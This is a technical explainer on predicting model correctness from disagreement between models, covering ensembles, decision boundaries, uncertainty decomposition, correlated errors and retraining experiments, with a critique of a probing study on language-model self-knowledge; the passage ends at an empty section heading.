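# Predicting whether a model is right when models disagree: ensembles, decision boundaries and tests of self-knowledge

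## Contested items and the claim made about them

Correctness prediction means estimating whether a model's answer is right before anyone checks it. Other models' answers are one source of evidence. If a question has a single right answer and two models disagree, one can tell that at least one of them is wrong without knowing the right answer. Researchers have used this for decades by building ensembles, which are groups of models for the same task whose predictions they average or compare.

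A contested item is a question on which the models being compared do not all give the same answer. Researchers have recently also begun using items on which two models disagree to test whether a language model's internal states contain information about its own correctness that no other model's states contain, which would be a kind of self-knowledge. The conclusions this test can support depend on why the models disagree on those questions and not on others.

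### Ten questions, two models

In the table below, two language models, M and N, name the capitals of ten countries. The capitals are real and the models' results are invented.

| Country | Capital | M's answer | N's answer | M correct | N correct | Probe score for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Paris | Paris | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Japan | Tokyo | Tokyo | Tokyo | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Egypt | Cairo | Cairo | Cairo | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
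| Canada | Ottawa | Ottawa | Ottawa | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Turkey | Ankara | Ankara | Istanbul | 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Kazakhstan | Astana | Almaty | Astana | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Nigeria | Abuja | Lagos | Abuja | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Myanmar | Naypyidaw | Yangon | Mandalay | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Morocco | Rabat | Rabat | Casablanca | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

M and N form a very small ensemble. The 1s and 0s are correctness labels, which have to be assigned by a rule, and that rule can be crude. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), a study of self-knowledge in language models, counts a factual answer as correct if any accepted form of the true answer appears anywhere in the generated text. Under that rule, a model that replied "Istanbul, not Ankara" would get a 1 for Turkey.

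Each answer comes from a set of scores. Suppose M gives Ankara a probability of 0.51 and Istanbul 0.49, while N gives the reverse. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) use the same probabilities in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to show how little two models need to differ to give different answers. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one answer to another. With two candidates, it lies where each has a probability of 0.5. The margin is how far a model's score for an input is from that switching point, so here it is 0.01 for both models. If M had given Ankara 0.99, its answer would have been the same, but its margin would have been 0.49.

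Difficulty is how often comparable models get an item wrong. It is a property of the item, shared across models. Two models give only a coarse estimate (0 for France, one half for Turkey, 1 for Australia), and more models give a finer one. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates difficulty from the right and wrong answers of many language models with the Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing. It gives each item a difficulty $b$ and each language model an ability $\theta$, and sets the probability of a right answer at

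$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}},$$

so that a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance.

The hardest items are not necessarily the contested ones. If two models each have probability $p$ of being right, independently of one another, then exactly one of them is right with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5, and 0.18 when $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1. In this table, Australia has the maximum possible difficulty, but M and N agree on it.

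The last column comes from a probe, a small classifier that makes predictions from a model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes the question). Here it predicts whether M's answer will be correct. Ashuach and colleagues take the activations at the end of the question, before the model has produced any of its answer. The activations can come from M itself (a self-probe) or from another model (an external probe).

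Researchers often grade a probe by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. M has six correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. France, Japan and Egypt each outscore all four wrong answers, for 12 pairs. Turkey and Canada outscore Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Myanmar but fall below Australia, for another 6. Morocco, at 0.50, outscores only Kazakhstan and Myanmar, for 2. The probe ranks 20 of the 24 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

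A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model or probe and the data used to test it. The difference can be large. *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, a 2023 interactive explainer from Google PAIR, describes a classifier of handwritten digits that must name a digit even when the drawing shows a shoe. The difference can also be slight. Every country on which M and N give different answers has a city larger than its capital, but only seven of the ten countries in the table do. A probe trained on all ten kinds of country would therefore be tested on a different mix if the test included only the contested ones.

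### Different answers and opposite correctness

M and N give different answers on five countries: Turkey, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Myanmar and Morocco. These contested items can be found by comparing the answers, but an answer key is needed to find the disagreement subset, which is the set of items on which exactly one of two models is correct. Here it has four members. Myanmar is excluded because the models answer Yangon and Mandalay, and neither is the capital.

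Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) drew this distinction in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, separating a classifier's class label from its "oracle" output, which is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. They called it "oracle" because computing it requires knowing the true label. Their disagreement measure is the share of items on which one classifier is correct and the other is incorrect. For M and N, this measure is 0.4, while the share of contested items is 0.5.

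Some measures of similarity treat Myanmar as a case of agreement. Error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses to compare image classifiers with people, starts from the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, and corrects it for the overlap that two independent models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ would have by chance:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

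M and N are each right on 60% of items, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.52; $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.6, and $k$ comes to 0.17. Goel and colleagues object that two models which were always wrong, each in its own way, would count as perfectly consistent. (Strictly, the formula then gives 0/0, but let the two share a single right answer and it gives 1.)

When a question has only two possible answers and two models disagree, one of them must be right. Lending decisions and predictions of reoffending often take this form, and they are the leading examples in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019). The paper gives the name "predictive multiplicity" to cases where one prediction problem allows several competing models with conflicting predictions.

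When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can disagree and both be wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions, using 71 models from the Helm leaderboard and 349 from HuggingFace's. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer on average 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on HuggingFace. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%, so the errors are far from independent. In the remaining 40% of these cases on Helm and 58% on HuggingFace, the two models gave different wrong answers.

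A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, account for this by asking 38 models each question five times and comparing all 25 pairings of answers for every two models, which gives a rate of disagreement for each question. Ashuach and colleagues instead have each model choose its most probable next token at every step, which gives one fixed answer per question. Their abstract describes the disagreement subset as questions with "conflicting predictions", but in their methods they define it as questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. These sets differ on open factual questions, because two models can give different wrong answers. Their tests use the definition based on correctness, which requires the answer key.

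### What a disagreement proves

Two experts who give different answers on a test cannot both have full marks, but two who agree on every answer could have any mark from zero to full. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, builds a formal logic of evaluation on this asymmetry.

The ten capitals show what can be inferred without an answer key. At most one model is right on each of the five contested items, and at most two are right on each of the other five, so M and N have at most 15 right answers out of 20 between them. In general, if two models differ on a share $d$ of the items, their average accuracy cannot exceed $1 - d/2$, which is 75% here. (The true figure is 60%.) But the bound does not show which model is more accurate. M could have all ten right and N five, or the reverse, or both could have none. Corrada-Emmanuel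 writes that there is "no privileged label or classifier" when only logical consistency is available.

In Corrada-Emmanuel's worked example, the two judges are the creators of a benchmark and the model GPT-4. Each judge compared 25 pairs of model outputs and marked the first as better, the second as better or the pair as a tie. The creators called ten ties and GPT-4 called three. Using only each judge's total for each verdict, Corrada-Emmanuel shows that no answer key lets both judges score above about 46% on all three verdicts. At least one judge must therefore fail any stricter standard, but the totals don't show which.

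How much would it be worth to know? *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an idea. At least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a person who always knew which model to believe would score 98.4%. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a wrong answer that popular can win a vote. (The 98.4% should not impress too much. Fifteen guessers choosing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.)

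For the same reason, agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of 4,264 shared items, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent. In the table's Australia example, both models answer Sydney, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error.

### The claim and its rival

Ashuach and colleagues found lower AUCs on the disagreement subset than on the full set of questions, which they regard as expected. They write that disagreement indicates "boundary regions where models exhibit higher uncertainty", where a model's pattern of right and wrong answers is less stable and so harder to predict. On this account, M and N disagree on Turkey because both are close to the boundary between answering Ankara and answering Istanbul. Small differences between the models then decide which answer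 each gives, and a probe has little information for predicting whether that answer is right. They support this explanation only by citing the 2017 paper on deep ensembles, which are copies of one network that start training from different random values.

The explanation is plausible, but disagreement alone does not establish it. M could assign a probability of 0.99 to Ankara while N assigns 0.99 to Istanbul. The models would then disagree even though neither is near its decision boundary.

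Distribution shift, the rival explanation, can produce this kind of confident split. Google PAIR illustrates both possibilities with an ensemble that colours points on a plane red or blue. Its members disagree near the boundary, and the band of disagreement widens with distance from the training data. Far from that data, training did not constrain the models, so their predictions can be "overconfident, but different". A contested item may therefore be a close call among cases like the training data, or a question unlike anything in it. The Kazakhstan item could be either or both.

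In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues consider a version of the rival explanation, "a general distributional shift near the decision boundary", in which harder examples might alter the models' internal representations in a way that favours self-probes whether or not the model has self-knowledge. This phrase covers both closeness to a decision boundary and unfamiliarity, which need separate tests. Unfamiliarity is also ambiguous, because an item may differ from the language model's training text or from the questions used to train the probe. The second kind of unfamiliarity matters for their experiment because they trained each probe on the full range of questions but scored it only on the disagreement subset.

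Scoring the probes on the disagreement subset helps separate two signals that a model's activations may contain. A shared signal is information about correctness that any model can extract from the question, such as that it concerns an obscure country. A model-specific signal is found only in one model's states, such as whether M managed to recall the name Astana. The three main models, of seven to nine billion parameters each, were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. With that much overlap, an external probe can predict M's success quite well by detecting whether N will succeed. This shortcut fails on the disagreement subset, because N is right exactly when M is wrong. The subset is a smaller and unusual sample, with between 1,588 and 2,320 of 10,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, depending on the pair of models, and between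 142 and 216 of about 1,000 from GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

The study reports that a self-probe outperforms an external probe on the contested items for factual questions, but not for mathematics. If contested items lie near decision boundaries, the self-probe may be detecting M's own margin, which N's states need not contain. That would be a real but modest model-specific signal. If the contested items are instead unlike the probes' training items, the difference may reflect only how well each probe works on unfamiliar questions, and the result would be weak evidence about self-knowledge.

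Ashuach and colleagues reject the shift explanation because, they argue, a shift would degrade self-probes and external probes alike, whereas the external probes lost more. A shift that made every question harder might well affect both alike. But the explanation they set out to answer was that the shift favours self-probes, and such a shift should make external probes lose more.

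## Theory: why models differ near a boundary and far from the data

Two models are likely to disagree on a question when its margin is small, which happens close to a decision boundary. They are also likely to disagree when they differ a great deal on questions of that kind, which can happen when the questions are unfamiliar. The rate of disagreement alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

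### Margin and spread

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. Each model computes a score and answers A if the score is above zero and B if it is below. Let each score be the sum of a margin $m$, which is the same for all models, and an error specific to that model. The errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, which we call the spread. The spread reflects everything that varies from model to model, such as the starting weights or the order of the training examples.

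A model then answers A with probability $\Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the errors are independent, one model answers A and the other B with probability

$$P(\text{disagree}) = 2\,\Phi(m/s)\,\bigl(1-\Phi(m/s)\bigr).$$

This has the same form as the formula $2p(1-p)$ for two models that are equally likely to be right, except that $p$ is now the chance of answering A, whether or not A is true. The probability of disagreement is 0.50 when $m/s$ is 0, 0.27 when it is 1 and 0.04 when it is 2.

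How often two models disagree depends only on the ratio of $m$ to $s$. A question with $m=1$ and $s=1$ splits them 27% of the time, and so does a question with $m=3$ and $s=3$. But the models can be much more confident when they split on the second question. Suppose the scores are log-odds, and one model's score equals the common margin while the other's is two spreads below it. On the first question the scores are 1 and −1, so the models give A probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and both are unsure. On the second the scores are 3 and −3, so the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and the models are confident in opposite answers.

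Both questions can arise from a single set of models. Suppose the inputs are points in a plane and the training data cluster around horizontal position $r=0$. Each model separates A from B with a straight line whose height at $r$ is $a + cr$, where $a$ and $c$ vary independently from model to model with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score of a point at height $y$ is $y - a - cr$, so its margin is $m = y$ and its spread is $s = \sqrt{1+r^2}$. A point in the middle of the data, one unit above the average line, has $m=1$ and $s=1$. A point about 2.8 units to the side and three units above the average line has $m=3$ and $s=3$. The second point is three times as far from the average boundary, but the models disagree on it just as often because their lines are more spread out away from the data.

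The second point is near a decision boundary if we measure distance in units of the spread. By that measure, the "boundary regions" of Ashuach and colleagues include every item the models disagree on, familiar or not, so the term does not rule out distribution shift. If "near" instead means that each model has a small margin, the term excludes items on which models confidently disagree, but disagreement alone does not show that an item is near a boundary.

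With several models, the mean and standard deviation of the scores on a question estimate $m$ and $s$ separately, whereas a count of the answers estimates only the ratio of the two. However, multiplying all of a model's scores by three changes none of its answers, and it would turn the first question's numbers into the second's. A large spread is therefore a sign of unfamiliarity only if it is large compared with the same models' spread on other questions.

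### The strip between two boundaries

In *Analysis of Decision Boundaries in Linearly Combined Neural Classifiers* (1996), Tumer and Ghosh analyzed what happens near a boundary to explain why averaging several classifiers reduces error. Their 1999 chapter, *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, gives the full derivation.

The best possible boundary between two classes is the point $x^*$ at which both are equally probable given the input. Even a classifier with this boundary makes mistakes where the classes overlap, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. A real classifier's output for class $i$ is the true probability plus some error $\varepsilon_i$, so its outputs for the two classes cross at a slightly different point, $x^* + b$. Close to $x^*$ one can treat the true probabilities as straight lines. Let $g$ be the difference between their slopes. (Tumer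 and Ghosh write $s$ for this slope.) Setting the two outputs equal gives

$$b = \frac{\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_j}{g}.$$

The boundary moves further if the outputs are noisier, or if the true probabilities change more slowly with the input. If the output errors are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the offset $b$ has variance $\sigma_b^2 = 2\sigma^2/g^2$. The classifier puts every input between $x^*$ and $x^*+b$ in the less probable class. The added error is the area of a triangle, $\tfrac{1}{2}gb^2$, which averages $\sigma^2/g$.

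In the margin-and-spread formula, an input at distance $d$ from $x^*$ has a margin $m = gd$. The difference between the two output errors has a standard deviation $s = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so $m/s = d/\sigma_b$. Two classifiers disagree when the input falls between their boundaries. If the errors are normal, this happens 27% of the time at a distance of $\sigma_b$ and 4% of the time at $2\sigma_b$.

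In this setting the boundary explanation is correct. Contested inputs lie in a strip around $x^*$, where the two classes are almost equally probable and every classifier has trouble. But the 1996 result assumes that each class's probability rises or falls steadily around the best boundary. According to the chapter, the learned boundaries should also be close to the best one, in regions where the training data contain similar numbers of examples from both classes. The derivation therefore does not cover an input far from any example, where a network may have a boundary that corresponds to nothing in the true probabilities.

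### Disagreement as missing information

Other work uses disagreement to choose which example to label next. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) trains a committee of models on the same labelled examples. The algorithm then finds an input that half the committee classifies as positive and half as negative, obtains the correct label, and retrains the committee with that example added.

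The justification uses the version space, which is the set of all rules consistent with the examples so far. Each student is a random draw from it. A new input divides the version space into the rules that label it positive and the rules that label it negative, and the teacher's answer eliminates one of the two parts. If the parts make up fractions $u$ and $1-u$ of the space, the expected information from the answer is

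$$-u\log_2 u-(1-u)\log_2(1-u)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when $u$ is one half. Computing $u$ directly is impractical for most models, so the committee's votes serve as an estimate.

Their simplest example is the high-low game. The teacher has a secret number between 0 and 1 and says whether each query is higher or lower than the secret. The secret must lie between the largest query that was too low and the smallest that was too high. Each student is a guess from that interval. If a new query divides the interval into fractions $u$ and $1-u$, two students disagree about it with probability $2u(1-u)$, which is the earlier formula with $u$ in place of $\Phi(m/s)$. Random queries become less useful as the interval shrinks, because most of them fall outside it. After ten random queries the interval has an average length of 1/6, whereas ten queries that each halve the interval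 reduce it to 1/1024.

In *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) showed that even a committee of two can make prediction error fall exponentially with the number of queries, as long as the information gained per query stays above a positive bound. Seung and colleagues found each query by screening random inputs until the committee members disagreed on one. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the students' error rate, so queries take longer to find as the students improve.

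In the high-low game, closeness to the boundary and lack of data are the same thing, because the interval where the boundary might be is also the gap between the nearest labelled examples. In more than one dimension, an input can have one without the other. Researchers on active learning (methods in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled) use the term "region of disagreement" for all inputs on which at least two consistent rules differ. For straight lines in a plane, this region widens away from the data, like the band in Google PAIR's illustration, so it contains both inputs near the boundary and inputs far from the data.

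The theory of query by committee also assumes that some student could match the teacher perfectly and that the teacher's labels contain no noise. Every input then has one correct label, so all disagreement reflects missing information, and labeling an input resolves the disagreement about it. Tumer and Ghosh start from overlapping classes, where more labels could locate $x^*$ more precisely but could never make the class of an input at $x^*$ predictable. So a committee might split on an item because the training data didn't determine the answer, or because the item has no reliable answer.

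### Disagreement in answers and in probabilities

The usual method for separating those two cases looks at the models' probabilities as well as their answers. It uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$, which is zero when one answer is certain and one bit when two answers are equally likely. For an ensemble of $K$ members with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and average prediction $\bar p$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

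The mutual information $I$ is how much one would expect to learn about the answer by finding out which member's prediction to use. Researchers conventionally treat the average member entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however good the model is, and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which model is right. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this decomposition as standard in active learning, in detecting unfamiliar inputs and in selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer.

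The table gives the three quantities, in bits, for ensembles of two members and questions with two possible answers.

| Members' probabilities for A | Same answer? | Total | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | tie | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |
| 0.99 and 0.60 | yes | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | no | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

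The first and last rows have the same total uncertainty for opposite reasons. Learning which member to trust would not reduce the uncertainty if both give 0.5, but would remove almost all of it if one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01.

The second row is the earlier case of M and N on Turkey. The item is contested, but the mutual information is close to zero because the two models assign almost the same probabilities. A truly ambiguous item can produce this result with any number of models, since their probabilities all lie close to 0.5 and tiny differences decide which answer each model gives. The models in the third row give the same answer, but their mutual information is about 700 times as large. A set of contested items is therefore a poor stand-in for items with high epistemic uncertainty, because it includes near-ties on which the models hardly differ and leaves out some items on which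 they differ a lot.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proves that mutual information equals half the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two randomly drawn members, plus a correction for the asymmetry of that divergence, which compares one probability distribution with another. When two members give probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the correction is negligible, and mutual information is in effect a measure of pairwise disagreement. When they give 0.99 and 0.01, the pairwise part is 1.62 bits and the correction is −0.70, for a total of 0.92 bits. The pairwise part can be infinite if one member gives zero probability to an answer that another considers possible.

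### Objections to the aleatoric and epistemic reading

The decomposition is an identity, so nobody disputes the arithmetic. What critics dispute is whether the two terms measure the two kinds of uncertainty.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict between predictions, not ignorance. If a learner knows nothing about the probability of answer A and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, all of its uncertainty should be epistemic. But its mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and the decomposition counts the other 0.72 bits as aleatoric uncertainty. A second learner knows that the answer is either certain to be A or certain not to be A, but has no idea which. It knows more than the first learner, yet its mutual information is higher, at a full bit. This objection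 matters less when mutual information is used as a graded measure of disagreement, since such a measure should detect conflict.

They also object that mutual information changes when the predictions shift without spreading out. It is lower for predictions spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 than for those spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85. The paper prints 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but working through the integrals gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the objection holds, though the effect is slight in this example. The effect is much larger near 0 and 1. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) traces it to the curvature of entropy, which weights the variance of each answer's probability by one over its mean. That weight is 2 at a mean of 0.5 and 100 at a mean of 0.01. Two members at 0.00 and 0.02 have about 35 times the mutual information of two members at 0.49 and 0.51, although the gap is the same. *An Isotropic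 Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) sets out an alternative that splits the variance instead of the entropy. This removes the effect, because the epistemic term is then the variance of the members' probabilities.

Wimmer and colleagues tested the entropy version on image classifiers, including ensembles of ten networks that differed in their random starting weights. As they reduced the resolution of the images, down to three pixels by three for handwritten digits, accuracy collapsed and the aleatoric term rose, but the ensembles' epistemic term stayed very low. They also trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and tested them on shapes closer and closer to squares. These shapes are near the boundary, so the aleatoric term should rise, and for the ensemble it roughly did. For a Laplace approximation, which samples variations of one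 trained network, most of the increase was in the epistemic term. On irregular polygons, which were unlike anything in training, almost all of the increase was in the epistemic term for the Laplace method, while both terms rose for the ensemble. Whether the same inputs counted as ambiguous or unfamiliar therefore depended on how the researchers generated the set of models.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues against defining epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. In the counterexample, inputs are of two types, and the training data contain only type 0, whose labels are fair coin flips. Type 1 inputs all have the same label, fixed by a hidden bit that has no effect on type 0. A learner facing a type 1 input therefore has one bit of uncertainty, all of it mutual information between the label and the hidden bit. More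 type 0 examples would not reduce this uncertainty, but a single type 1 example would remove it. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce. Among items on which models disagree, the second kind corresponds to questions unlike the training set.

Young also proves that disagreement in an ensemble need not track either kind of epistemic uncertainty. One proof covers models trained over many datasets to give the best prediction from the data they are shown. If training succeeds, every member makes the same prediction. In the hidden-bit problem they would all give 0.5, and their mutual information would be zero, as in the first row of the table. Disagreement in such an ensemble therefore can't be used to tell a coin toss from a fact that no member has had a chance to learn.

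The other proof concerns networks that fit a fixed training set exactly, which is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble. Training adjusts the weights only in directions that the data constrain, and leaves the random starting values in place elsewhere. The variance between members at a new input $x_\star$ is then

$$\alpha^2 \lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2,$$

where $P_N x_\star$ is the part of the input in the unconstrained directions and $\alpha$ is the scale of the starting weights. This is a formula for $s^2$, the square of the spread. It supports the idea that unfamiliar inputs produce disagreement, since the spread grows as more of the input lies outside what the training data cover. But it also grows with $\alpha$, which an engineer chooses. For an item with a margin of 3, tripling $\alpha$ so that the spread goes from 1 to 3 would raise the rate of disagreement from 0.3% to 27%, with no change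 in the item or the training data.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that this mutual information is a Bayesian quantity, which requires the model's parameters to be random. Retrained copies of a network can count as random draws from some distribution. But two language models from different developers are not draws from any distribution that anyone has specified, and giving each a weight of one half is a convention.

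The measure can still be useful for its original purpose. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) concludes that these quantities can help in choosing which data to collect even when they are poor estimates of what researchers take them to measure. That is enough for query by committee, but explaining why models disagree requires accurate estimates.

### When models share their errors

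The margin-and-spread formula assumes that the models' errors are independent, which is the assumption that fails most often. A question with a margin of zero lies exactly on the average boundary, so each model is as likely to answer A as B. If the errors of two models have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that they disagree on such a question is $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. This is 0.5 when $\rho$ is 0, one third when $\rho$ is 0.5 and only 0.15 when $\rho$ is 0.89. Most pairs of models with positively correlated errors therefore agree even on a question on the boundary.

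The figure of 0.89 comes from Tumer and Ghosh's chapter, where it is the estimated correlation between two training runs of the same network on sonar recordings of underwater objects. They show that averaging $N$ classifiers with correlation $\delta$ multiplies the added error by

$$\frac{1+\delta(N-1)}{N}.$$

Averaging seven classifiers would reduce the added error to one seventh if their errors were independent, but 91% of it remains when the correlation is 0.89. In the experiment, averaging seven runs lowered the total error rate only from 7.47% to 7.11%. Combining networks that used two different sets of features from the recordings gave a correlation of −0.06, and the error rate of seven networks fell to 4.20%, even though networks using only the second set were wrong 9.95% of the time.

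A bias common to all the models is worse, because averaging does not reduce it. The margin $m$ points towards the answer the models favour, which may be false. If the models favour Sydney as the capital of Australia with $m/s = 2$, two of them will both answer Sydney 95.5% of the time and disagree 4.4% of the time. They rarely disagree because the item is far from their decision boundaries, but nearly all their answers are wrong.

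*Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level* (Inoue, 2019) found this pattern in two image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Inoue sorted 50,000 photographs by the first network's confidence. In the most confident tenth, the first network misclassified 43 of 5,000 images, and the second gave the same wrong label for all 43. In the next tenth, the two networks gave different labels for only 3 of the first network's 139 errors. Inoue attributes this to classifiers missing a boundary altogether, because they lack suitable training data or are not flexible enough. If a small region of one class lies inside a large region of another and no network has learned the small region, they will all be confidently wrong there. An input in such a region may be very close to a true boundary but not near any learned one.

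How often models disagree depends on how many errors they make and how much those errors overlap. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) describes the extremes for questions with two answers. Two models that err on exactly the same inputs never disagree. If no two models err on the same input, every error produces a disagreement, so ten models with error rates of 10% can produce a disagreement on every item.

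The size of a split does not show which side is correct either. In *How many classifiers do we need?*, Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024) imagine an ensemble in which 75% of the classifiers always give one label and 25% always give another. The votes would be identical whether the majority was right on every item, on half of them or on none.

Inferring accuracy from disagreement requires an assumption about shared errors. *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023) assumes a condition called competence, which roughly requires items that most members get right to outnumber those that most get wrong. For questions with two answers, if members have an average error rate of $e$ and an average disagreement rate of $d$, the majority vote of a competent ensemble is wrong at most $2e-d$ of the time. With $e$ at 20% and $d$ at 30%, the limit is 10%. With $d$ at 5%, it is 35%, which is higher than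 the average member's error rate. The paper finds that competence holds across a range of image, text and tabular tasks, but checking it requires the true labels.

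## Retraining experiments: where copies of one network disagree

The margin-and-spread formula treats each model's error as a random draw. Researchers can make such draws by training one network several times, changing only the random numbers that set its starting weights and the order of its training examples. Any disagreements between the resulting copies are therefore due to chance. Two language models from different developers also differ in size, data and training method, which makes it much harder to tell why they disagree on a question.

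Most retraining experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used image classifiers that are tiny by current standards, so their error rates are out of date. Researchers have since studied ready-made models as well. *Consensus vs. Controversy* (Lee, 2026) compared 12 pretrained image classifiers of different designs. The older experiments are still useful because they can separate the effects of chance from those of design, which a comparison of that kind cannot do.

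### Maps of decision regions

A 32-by-32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so nobody can draw the whole decision boundary of a network that classifies such images. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) drew flat slices of it instead. They took three photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes such as airplane, frog and bird, and laid a plane through them, so that each point on the plane is a weighted blend of the three. They coloured each point by the class a trained network assigned to it, then retrained the network from new starting weights and drew the same plane again.

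Maps from repeated runs of one architecture were very similar, while different architectures produced consistently different maps. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, all had similar regions. On a plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (two designs that cut an image into patches) classified one area as automobiles on every run, but the convolutional networks had no such area.

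Somepalli and colleagues measured this with a reproducibility score, the share of points that two networks assign to the same class. They averaged it over 500 planes with 2,500 points on each. In the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, they also compared the copies' answers on 10,000 ordinary test images. The table gives both results as rates of disagreement, next to the error rate.

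| Architecture | Disagreement on blended points | Disagreement on test images | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 16.3% | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 33.5% | 17.5% | 18.0% |
| Vision transformer | 24.9% | 13.1% | 24.5% |

Wider convolutional networks, with more filters in each layer, were more reproducible, and the widest had the highest score of all, at 86.6%. In a second experiment, Somepalli and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18 from 1 to 64 and gave a fifth of the training images random false labels. Very narrow and very wide networks were both highly reproducible. But at a width of about 10, where the network has barely enough capacity to fit its training data, the maps split into many small fragments that changed from run to run.

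The mislabelled training images lay very close to a decision boundary when the network had a width of 10, but in the middle of regions assigned to the false class when it had a width of 64. Every run used the same false labels, so copies of the wide network would tend to agree on a wrong answer around those images, far from a decision boundary.

These maps support the boundary explanation only indirectly. If two maps differ only in where their borders lie, the copies disagree in the strips between those borders, as in Tumer and Ghosh's analysis. But Somepalli and colleagues did not measure how close the disagreements were to a boundary. Where one network has a region that another lacks, as with the automobiles, the two can disagree well inside that region.

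Copies of ResNet-18 disagreed on blended images four times as often as on test images, but this result doesn't separate the two explanations either. Many blends are near a decision boundary, because a path from a frog image to a bird image has to cross one somewhere. A half-frog, half-bird blend is also unlike any photograph in the training set.

Somepalli and colleagues also mapped planes through images of random pixels, which are very unfamiliar inputs. They proved that a sufficiently smooth network gives nearly the same output over most of the space of possible images. Consistent with this, a DenseNet, another convolutional design, classified all the random images as birds, and a vision transformer classified them as frogs or automobiles. The two networks therefore disagreed on every image, although the DenseNet's maps had no boundary near them. Because the networks have different designs,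 this does not show that two copies of the DenseNet would disagree.

Disagreement also depends on the training method. Replacing the standard optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) with Adam raised disagreement between copies of the vision transformer from 24.9% to 30.5% of blended points. For ResNet-18, adding sharpness-aware minimization lowered it from 16.3% to 12.8%, while test accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points. In Young's formula, the scale of the starting weights also affects the spread.

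### Disagreement rates and error rates

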